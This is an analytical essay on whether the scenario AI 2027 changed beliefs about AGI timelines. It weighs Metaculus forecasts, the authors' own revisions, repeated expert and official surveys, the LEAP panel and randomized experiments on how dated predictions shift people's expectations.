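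Forecasters may also change how they read the criteria. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI. Another replied that the question is about its specific criteria, not weak AGI in general. The gap between the two has grown since then. Todd reports that AI scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by September 2026, so forecasters are unlikely to be waiting for AI to pass the SAT maths criterion. Their dates may depend more on when someone will test one system on all the other criteria, including an Atari game, and a scenario about automated AI research has little bearing on that.

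The medians for the two questions sometimes move in opposite directions, which also suggests that something other than general beliefs about AGI affects them. In October 2025, the median for the weakly general question moved later, from May to October 2027, while the median for the harder question moved earlier, from October to June 2033. If forecasters had only come to expect slower AI progress, both medians should have moved later.

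Finally, forecasters copy one another. In Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the company says that sharing reasons in the comments lets forecasters learn from each other and refine their estimates. This may improve accuracy, but it makes 1,800 forecasts worth fewer than 1,800 independent opinions. For an average of n forecasts whose errors have a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent forecasts is

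n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a hypothetical correlation of 0.1, the mean of 1,800 forecasts is only about as informative as the mean of 10 independent ones. A median behaves somewhat differently but has the same problem. One respected user who had read *AI 2027* could move many others who hadn't, but so could one with a poor argument, just as easily.

### Did forecasters name AI 2027?

Forecasters' stated reasons provide a test of whether a scenario influenced their timelines, which can't be determined from their medians alone. For example, two forecasters might both move their medians from 2032 to 2030, one citing a new model and the other citing the scenario.

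Metaculus lets users propose "key factors" for a question and vote on them. None of the factors shown in two lists, one from Anthony and one from Longterm Wiki, names *AI 2027*. Anthony's list, from October 2025, has five factors for the weakly general question. A war over Taiwan led with 27 votes, followed by a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, with 22. Longterm Wiki shows eight factors for the harder question, as of March 2026. The most popular of these were a war between China and Taiwan, with 84 votes, and strong US regulation of AI companies, with 52.

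These lists are a poor record of why people changed their forecasts. A factor is something that might happen in future, so an already published text hardly fits the format. The comments would be a better place to look. The harder question had 622 comments in autumn 2025 and 670 a year later, so someone could read everything posted since April 2025 in a day and count how many forecasters cite the scenario as a reason for changing their forecasts. But most of the 1,900 forecasters have not commented in that period, and those who explain themselves in public may not be typical.

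Todd's account is more detailed, and he mostly credits capability trends. He already argued in March 2025, the month before *AI 2027* came out, that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He says his forecasts early that year were too slow because he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that he had corrected this by the end of 2025. He discusses the scenario, but as a forecast to score against what happened.

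### How the authors and their collaborators revised their dates

*AI 2027* has explained its revisions more fully than almost any other forecast. Its main early milestone was originally the superhuman coder, an AI that matches the best human coder but is faster and cheaper. In December 2025 the milestone became the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The two milestones are similar, but some of the difference between an older and a newer date may come from the change in definition.

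| When | Whose forecast | Change | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | Kokotajlo | Coder milestone moved later, to 2029 | Improved models of timelines; slightly slower progress than expected |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | METR's data, new AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Early 2032 to about mid-2030 | Faster growth on METR's measure; coding agents in real use |
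| April 2026 | FutureSearch | 2032 to 2031 | Events that resembled *AI 2027* |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Slightly earlier | Speed-ups from AI coding tools; AI company revenue |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing |

In 2025 the authors' dates moved later, as did Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI that autumn. The AI Futures Project later said it had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025 because METR had not yet published its study of the question. By the end of the year, the group thought AI was helping programmers about as much as the group had assumed it was at the start.

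Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with actual outcomes and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which gave them another reason to expect slower progress. At that rate, the scenario's rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay those dates further. By July 2026, new data had raised their preliminary figure to about 75%.

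Publishing *AI 2027* may have lengthened some people's timelines by giving them a dated story against which real progress looked slow. Kokotajlo wrote in a post that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays the post from the Guardian. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, said that many other people had pushed their dates back over the past year as they realised how uneven AI performance is. Murray's remark is second-hand evidence about other forecasters' reasons, and Metaculus only partly supports it, since in October 2025 the weakly general median moved later while the median for the harder question moved earlier.

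Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed course in spring 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four reasons. They had switched to a newer version of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They had also added data from three new models. Kokotajlo now estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5 months, down from 5.5 for both. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough to cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one.

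Their numbers allow an estimate of how much some of these reasons mattered. Going from one year to three takes log2(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At 4 months per doubling, dropping that requirement saves about 6 months, roughly a third of Kokotajlo's 18-month revision. The faster doubling time probably accounts for much of the rest. This estimate is simplified, because their model allows the doubling time itself to change, but it leaves little of the revision to be explained by reasons they didn't mention.

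The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two more methods that August. The group's preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. If AI makes them 1.5 times as productive, the gain is 0.5. The method estimates how often this gain doubles, then extrapolates until it is large enough for an automated coder. The other method uses AI companies' revenue.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that is a speed-up from AI of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough for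 a company to replace all its human researchers, would arrive before 2029. He and his colleagues now all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

METR's estimate moved other forecasters too, which makes it a useful comparison for *AI 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes many people revising their timelines and naming METR as the reason. He thought their new dates were closer to the truth, but that they should have moved months earlier because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying similar things about their own pace. If he is right, forecasters can respond strongly to a publication that adds little new information, provided they trust its source, and a scenario could have the same effect. But if *AI 2027* had moved experienced forecasters that strongly in April 2025, we would expect to find similar public revisions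 naming it.

### The forecaster who did cite the scenario

The clearest case comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose team contributed the latest dates to the original *AI 2027* timelines forecast. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of those forecasters moved his median for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031 because real events had come to resemble the scenario. In the scenario, the leading company's AI becomes a good hacker because it has learned to code, and the company keeps a powerful model to itself. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and released the model to only about 40 organisations. The forecaster also compared the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to the part of the scenario where officials sideline people sympathetic to AI safety.

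One forecaster thought the scenario farfetched when he first studied it. A year later, he wrote that its parallels with the news had raised his probability that later parts of the story would happen. This fits the argument that a scenario influences beliefs when later news resembles it.

This is one person, though, and a very unusual reader, since he had helped produce the forecast. The change was also only a year. He admitted that he couldn't measure how many of the scenario's details were right, and noted that China, which plays a major part in the story, had been largely absent. Some of the parallels are weak evidence about timing. A dispute between the Pentagon and an AI company is about as likely whether superhuman coders arrive in 2028 or 2032, so it shouldn't move the date much. The hacking result is better evidence, but a forecaster could have learned about it from Anthropic without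 reading *AI 2027*.

The authors' explanations have a different weakness, because they could hardly cite their own scenario as a reason to change their minds, and forecasters in general may prefer to credit a dataset over a story. But the scenario's text stayed the same while they moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Something else must have changed to produce both movements, and the evidence they name did change at about the right times.

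### Whether forecasts drive news coverage

A scenario might also affect public beliefs through a loop in which it moves forecasts, journalists report the forecasts, and the reports change more people's beliefs. Parts of this loop clearly exist. The Decoder reported on the Metaculus median, and in October 2025 Metaculus showed forecasters recent news stories beside its question on weakly general AI, including one about OpenAI's plan for an AI researcher by 2028. It is harder to show that a change in a forecast leads to more coverage.

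Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, tested whether journalists quote a prediction market's odds more often after heavy one-sided trading moves its price. People on these markets trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents for a share that pays a dollar implies a 62% chance. The researchers linked 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 to 6,990 news articles and identified 44,976 occasions when heavy one-sided trading had moved a price by at least five percentage points. They then compared how often journalists quoted each market's odds after such a move with how often they did so in ordinary weeks.

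Journalists quoted the odds about 33% more often in the three days after a large price move. Ibrahim and Zaki stress that this is only an association. An election debate, for example, could both move the price and prompt journalists to write about the odds. When Ibrahim and Zaki counted only quotations from the days after the move, the increase was still about 27%, but this doesn't rule out a shared cause, because traders often react to news before reporters publish.

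Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the result did not replicate for technology markets. Quotations were about 27% more frequent after large moves in 2024 but about 9% less frequent in the 2025 data, which they had set aside to check their 2024 findings. They suggest that the press already covers product announcements directly and has little need to quote odds about them. The same probably applies to much AI news, since a journalist writing about o3 could report on the model itself.

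A market's existing prominence was a much better predictor of whether it was quoted than the size of its price move. In a model that put both on the same scale, the coefficient was 0.61 for previous trading volume and 0.16 for the size of the move. Metaculus has no trading, so these figures don't transfer directly, but they suggest that journalists may quote its AGI medians because the questions are well known, whether or not the dates have just changed. If so, a rise in articles about AGI forecasts after April 2025 would be poor evidence that *AI 2027* had changed the forecasts.

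## Expert, official and public surveys repeated over time

Survey organisers choose whom to ask, unlike Metaculus, where users decide whether to forecast. If an organiser puts the same question to similar people before and after a scenario is published, the answers show how far beliefs moved in between, though not why. *AI 2027* was published between two such efforts. The longest-running survey of AI researchers last collected answers in December 2024, four months before publication, and a newer panel of experts started two months after it.

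### How far AI researchers moved before AI 2027

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ*, the group writes to every author it can reach from leading AI conferences and journals, does not mention risk in the invitation, and repeats almost every question unchanged.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the survey's two questions about human-level AI. Some respondents say when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The rest say when they expect every occupation to be fully automatable. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast for each question reaches a 50% chance.

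| When researchers answered | Answers analysed | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 | – |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, summarises them. Accounts of the 2022 survey differ by a year. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a wait of 36.6 years, which ends in 2059, but the later comparison uses 2060.

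Surveyed researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 18 years earlier in about 28 months. *AI 2027* can't have caused any of that shift. The first 13 years of it came between a survey that preceded ChatGPT and one that followed it, when no widely read scenario was circulating. The researchers had also already considered the scenario's dates, since their combined forecast in October 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

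The latest five-year shift in the forecast date is harder to attribute, because Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* six months before the December 2024 survey. It may have changed some respondents' forecasts, but so may the models released in the fourteen months between surveys, and the date had moved faster in the fourteen months before that. An existing AI Impacts question, which asks respondents how much thought they have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, could help a little. If *Situational Awareness* drove the change, dates should have moved most among people who have thought a lot about the subject and little among those who can't remember thinking about it. An equal change in both groups would point to something that every AI researcher notices, such as better models.

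Suppose AI Impacts had run another survey in December 2025. The forecast date would have been about 2038 if it had kept moving at its most recent pace of five years every fourteen months, about 2034 if it had moved at the average pace since 2022, and 2042 if it had stopped moving. Any date between 2034 and 2042 would therefore be compatible with *AI 2027* having had no effect on these researchers.

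Worry also grew before the scenario came out. Portfolio reports that the median chance researchers gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A small shift in opinion could have caused this rise, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers and the median can jump from one to the next. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If slightly more than 1% of all the researchers had answered lower, the median would have been below 10%.

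The researchers gave earlier dates and were more worried, but they did not agree on policy. In 2024, 34% preferred faster AI development over the next five years and 34% preferred slower, although support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

### How a 50% date can move when nobody changes their mind

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fits a distribution to each person's answers, then combines the distributions into a single curve. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* In an invented example, three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The mean is 50%, so a curve based on the mean reaches 50% in 2040. The median is only 40%, so a curve based on the median reaches 50% later. Changing the method between surveys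 could therefore be mistaken for a shift in researchers' beliefs.

The respondents have also changed. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023, so some of the 13-year shift could come from asking different researchers. The last two surveys drew on the same six venues, but the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. In the most extreme case, the third of respondents who dropped out would be those with the latest dates, and the previous 33rd-percentile date would become the median even if nobody had changed their mind.

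Nothing suggests that the bias was that large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts has found biases in the opposite direction. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. These staff might well expect it sooner than other researchers do.

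An October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews should not be used to extend the series. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the middle respondent expected it by about 2031. The gap between that date and the 2042 of December 2024 doesn't show that timelines collapsed after *AI 2027*, because Cybernews asked about AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than beating people at every task for less money. The sample was also so small that sampling error alone could move a share near 50% by almost 10 points either way.

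### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of policymakers are much rarer than surveys of researchers. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, all from American counties, municipalities and townships. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials, drew a new random sample each time, first in the spring before ChatGPT's release and then in the spring after it.

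| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Given sampling error at these sample sizes, the 18-point rise in support for regulation could be anywhere from about 12 to 24 points. A change in the party mix doesn't explain the rise, because Republicans, who support regulation less, made up 55% of the first sample and 59% of the second.

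Officials became much keener on regulation in general, but Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in their support for any specific policy, such as retraining workers or auditing AI used in hiring. They also found no statistically significant change in how officials expected AI to affect jobs, surveillance, democracy or any of the other specific outcomes up to 2050.

Part of that contrast may come from the survey's design. Every official answered the question about regulation in general, but each saw only five of the fifteen specific policies, so each policy received about 170 answers in each year. With that few answers, the survey could easily miss a change of less than about 11 points. The growing pessimism about AI's effects to 2100 also calls for caution, because Hatz and colleagues used that question as the outcome of an experiment within the survey and left it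 out of the statistical tests they ran on the other questions.

Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out influences other than ChatGPT. For example, GPT-4 and the first of the two open letters had also come out before the second survey. The researchers did not ask officials when they expected AGI, so the results concern policy views rather than timeline beliefs.

The survey still helps in estimating how large an effect to expect. If all the AI news of that year moved support for regulation by 18 points, a single scenario would probably move it by much less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change, a researcher would need about 4,400 officials in each survey, more than eight times as many as took part. A repeat in 2025 with the original sample size could easily have missed a real effect of *AI 2027*.

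### The expert panel that began after AI 2027

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The institute sought out people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

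LEAP started in June 2025, so its first answers already include any effect *AI 2027* had on the panel. Those answers show that most experts' views were far from the scenario soon after it came out. The vast majority of their forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting. That counts against the idea that the scenario had persuaded experts in general, but they might have forecast even slower progress without it.

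The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repeat of an early survey question. Panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium such as agriculture.

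| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Expectations rose, but many things happened in those nine months, including the release of the Citrini memo and of Claude Mythos Preview. Panelists also write down their reasons, and Murphy and colleagues had analysed 1.7 million words of them by November 2025. Searching these for *AI 2027* would be an easy way to test whether experts credit it. The panelists wrote them in private while making their forecasts.

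The 2026 update includes a date for AGI, but there is no earlier estimate to compare it with. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters said 2047. Because the year is conditional, an expert who gave both median answers would see only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050. To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance must reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. Experts put the 75% point at 2065, so the 62.5% point falls in about 2057.

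Different respondents and a different question may explain why the dates from the AI Impacts surveys and LEAP (2047, 2042 and 2050) appear to show experts' timelines lengthening after *AI 2027*. LEAP's AGI must outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost at most five times as much as human labour, while AI Impacts asks about AI that can do every task at a lower cost than people.

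### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's first survey also described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, objects that even the slow option contains a great deal of progress. In that option, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, produce a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and book a week's family holiday, while household robots load dishwashers in some homes. Respondents had no option in which progress roughly stops, and the critic worries that this anchors them to treat substantial progress as the minimum and raise their own estimates.

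A co-author replied in the comments, noting that such comments are not the institute's official position. The instructions asked respondents to choose the scenario that best matched their view, so someone who expected less than the "slow" scenario described could still choose it, and the co-author thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Other questions, including the one about AI's impact by 2040, cover a wider range of outcomes. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

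The critic answered that the choices can still influence people who are told to pick the "best match". This seems right, even for experts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers' 50% date differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. But the critic hasn't shown that anchoring happened here, or how large it was. Testing this would require giving a random half of the panel a version with a slower option. The author said that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the institute would publish more on them.

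Another complaint was that *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, treated a predicted share of votes as a probability. LEAP had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, and the announcement presented the average answer as a 23% "chance" of rapid progress. A forecaster might think rapid progress is 60% likely, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. That forecaster could answer with the average share, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, which is close to 60%, or with the single most likely share, which is 90%. The author defended the method as a way to reward accurate forecasts on questions with no objective answer, but the complaint led the institute to reword the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

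A biased question can still be useful for measuring influence if the bias stays constant. If the wording adds 10 points to every result, the change between surveys is unaffected. But the meanings of the three labels will shift as AI improves. The slow scenario will come to resemble the present, and panelists may move to "moderate" even if their expectations for 2030 haven't changed.

Results from different studies do not form a trend either, even when the studies use the same scenarios. In LEAP's first survey, the average expert gave 28% to slow progress and the remaining 72% to moderate or rapid progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same three scenarios and found that the average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. The 11-point difference does not necessarily mean that expectations fell, because the second figure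 covers only economists and comes from a question that asked directly for probabilities.

### What the public expects

Public concern about AI was also rising before *AI 2027*. Hatz and colleagues reviewed earlier polls and noted that the few that repeated their questions seemed to show growing worry about AI's risks.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) provides a good baseline for expected dates in Sweden. It reports a survey of 1,026 adults from a random sample, conducted between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, and the public placed this more than 20 years away. More people, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, perhaps because that question did not require robots that could do every job, including physical ones. Repeating both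 questions now would show how far Swedish expectations have moved since before *AI 2027*. The comparison should include people who said AI would never do all jobs, because a scenario might first persuade them that this will happen at all, and only then affect when they expect it.

Comparing different polls is as risky for public opinion as it is for expert opinion. According to Portfolio, 17% of American adults in a 2025 Pew Research Center report expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, while 42% of the public did in LEAP's spring 2026 survey. The expert figures were nearly the same, at 56% in the Pew report and 57.5% in LEAP's survey. The gap in the public figures is much more likely to come from differences in who answered and which options they had than from a sudden rise in optimism among the public alone.

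Gallup has long asked Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. *AI 2027* uses this question to track public concern, and has 4% of Americans naming AI at one point in 2027. In a poll of 1,000 people, that would be 40 respondents, with a margin of error of about 12, so a rise from 1% to 4% would be detectable. But the rise would measure attention to AI relative to other problems, not beliefs about it. Someone could become convinced that AGI will arrive in 2027 and still name inflation, and a recession could push AI down the list even as worry about it grew.

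### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts and Hatz et al. ran repeated cross-sections, which put the same questions to a new sample each time. These show how a group's average changed, but not which individuals changed their answers. LEAP is a panel, so it surveys the same people each time. Among those who answered both of its surveys on AI's impact by 2040, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. In a cross-section, most of these increases and decreases would have offset each other in the average.

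Panels also detect small changes more easily, because each person serves as their own comparison. If r is the correlation between a person's two answers, s the spread of answers and n the number of people, the standard error of the average change is

s × √(2 × (1 − r) / n)

The correlation r between answers in the two surveys is zero when each survey samples different people. Suppose r is 0.7 in a panel, which surveys the same people twice. With 200 people in each survey and a standard deviation of one level, the standard error of the change in the average answer is 0.10 for separate samples and about 0.055 for the panel. A true rise of 0.2 levels would be borderline significant with separate samples and clearly significant with the panel.

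A drawback of panels is that their members may stop being typical. Some drop out, and someone who answers questions about AI every month may start to follow AI news more closely. Cross-sectional surveys avoid this, but the population they sample can change between surveys. AI Impacts invites recent authors, so by 2024 its list would have included students who entered the field because of ChatGPT. Such newcomers could shift the group's forecast date, as new users can on Metaculus.

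Neither design can attribute a change in beliefs to a scenario unless the survey also records who came across it. Suppose 5% of a panel read *AI 2027* and each moved their expected date ten years earlier. The panel's average would move by six months, which ordinary fluctuation could hide. Separating readers from non-readers would reveal the ten-year shift. If the panel had at least two surveys before publication, it would also show whether readers' dates were already moving faster than non-readers' before they read it.

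Researchers have to ask about exposure after asking about dates, or the title might remind respondents of 2027. They should ask separately about the text, Floyd's video, interviews and news articles, since more people probably saw the video than finished the text. Some people will also claim to have read things they haven't, and researchers can estimate how many by including an invented title in the list. If 12% say they have read *AI 2027* and 5% say they have read a scenario that doesn't exist, the true share of readers is nearer (0.12 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 7%. In that case, roughly four in ten of those who claimed to have read *AI 2027* would not have read it, and counting them as readers would make any effect of the scenario look smaller than it was.

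## Experiments and before-and-after studies of exposure

People who chose to read *AI 2027* probably already differed from people who didn't, so differences between the two groups in a survey may not come from reading it. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads a text. Several research teams have run such experiments with texts about AI, though apparently none has tested *AI 2027* on its own.

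### What random assignment removes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers of a scenario give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and non-readers give it 25%. The gap has two parts:

observed gap = effect of reading + gap that would have existed anyway

If the readers would have said 35% without the scenario, reading it added only 5 of the 15 points. A survey taken afterwards can't measure what they would have said without reading it.

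If a coin toss decides who reads a scenario, readers and non-readers would on average have given the same answers without it, because the toss is unrelated to their jobs, politics, interest in AI or any differences that nobody thought to measure. Random assignment also helps separate the scenario's effect from the effects of other events. Suppose a researcher had randomly given people either *AI 2027* or an unrelated text on 3 April 2025, then surveyed everyone in May. Both groups would have lived through the release of o3, so subtracting one group's average answer from the other's would remove o3's effect, except for any extra effect it had on people who had read the scenario. Monthly data on speeches or searches can't separate the two effects this way.

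Chance differences between the groups remain, but they shrink as the groups grow. Researchers often measure effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 SD, and with 1,600 it is 0.035 SD. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.1 SD equals 5 percentage points.

### Telling people a date

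The experiment closest to the claim about timeline beliefs took place a year before *AI 2027* came out. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of three texts that dated job losses from "transformative AI" to 2026, 2030 or 2060. In the texts, experts predicted that machines could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. Everyone then said when they expected AI to automate their own job and other people's, how worried they were, and which policies they supported.

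People who read the texts expected automation somewhat sooner, but UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article from Menon's university, describes the change as small. Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three texts, reading any of them raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

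Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. If so, a scenario set two years ahead could fail to convince readers for the same reason. But a significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 don't show that the two dates had different effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a single text's effect only if that effect was at least 0.16 SD. Pooling the texts lowers that threshold to 0.13 SD. The same small effect from all three texts could therefore have produced this pattern.

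### Telling people an expert's estimate

*Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment in which expert estimates changed workers' beliefs. In May and June 2024, the researchers surveyed full-time workers in the United States and Japan. They told one random group that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and told another group that the estimate was 47%. Workers estimated the share of jobs AI would replace in one, five and ten years, both before and after seeing the figure. The analysis covers 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese.

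Workers' estimates moved only a little toward the expert figure. The coefficient in the table is the number of points by which each extra point in the expert figure raised the later estimate, among workers with the same first estimate. Multiplying it by 33, the difference between the two expert figures (47 and 14), gives the gap the experiment created between the two groups' later estimates.

| Forecast horizon | Coefficient, Japan | Gap, Japan | Coefficient, US | Gap, US |
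|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.03 | 1.0 point | 0.02 | 0.7 points |
| 5 years | 0.07 | 2.3 points | 0.05 | 1.7 points |
| 10 years | 0.11 | 3.6 points | 0.07 | 2.3 points |

Aoki and colleagues describe the 0.03 as an update of 3 percentage points for each 1-point difference, which is 100 times too large. Even for the ten-year forecast, which workers changed most often, 59% in Japan and 46% in the United States gave the same answer twice. Americans who were confident in their first ten-year estimate responded about a third as strongly as those who weren't, as Bayes' rule would suggest.

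The two experiments therefore conflict less than their headlines do. Both found small changes in answers to the questions closest to the information people had received. Aoki and colleagues could detect theirs more easily because they had twice as many Americans in each group and knew everyone's earlier answer. They also asked people to estimate the same kind of quantity they had just read about, whereas Menon and Zhang mostly asked about worries and policies, which don't follow directly from a date. Their figures may also have been easier to believe. The median worker's first estimates were 10%, 20% and 30% for the three horizons, so neither 14% nor 47% was wildly different. A prediction of mass job losses by 2026 probably seemed much less plausible in March 2024.

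In Japan, 75% of the group that saw the higher figure were willing to use generative AI at work, against 70% of the other group. In the United States, the share was 63% in both groups. Aoki and colleagues estimate that each 1-point rise in a Japanese worker's one-year forecast makes that worker 4.9 points more likely to want to use AI, which is roughly the 5-point gap in willingness divided by the 1-point gap in forecasts. This estimate assumes that the higher figure affected willingness only by changing one-year forecasts, but the figure also raised longer-term forecasts and may have made AI seem more important overall.

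Information can also reassure people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, gave a random group of Americans and Germans scientific findings on how automation is likely to affect jobs, and their concern fell. People's responses depended on what they already believed. In principle, the same is true of a scenario, since someone who expected AGI in 2026 could read *AI 2027* and move their date later.

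### Texts that propose a policy or warn of disaster

Policy views may move more when the text proposes a policy. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly showed people an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. Each statement ended with a politician's promise to protect workers (pessimistic), promote the technology (optimistic) or do both (balanced).

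The table shows changes in percentage points relative to the control group, where 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Give pro-market arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | +8.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | +2.9 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | – |

The 6.7-point rise is about 0.14 SD, which Menon and Zhang could easily have missed. Battiston and colleagues had enough participants to detect effects half that size, so sample size may explain part of the difference between the studies. The promises may explain more of it, because Menon and Zhang only told people that a problem was coming, while the pessimistic politician also told them what to do about it. *AI 2027* recommends no policy, so its effect on policy views might be closer to what Menon and Zhang found.

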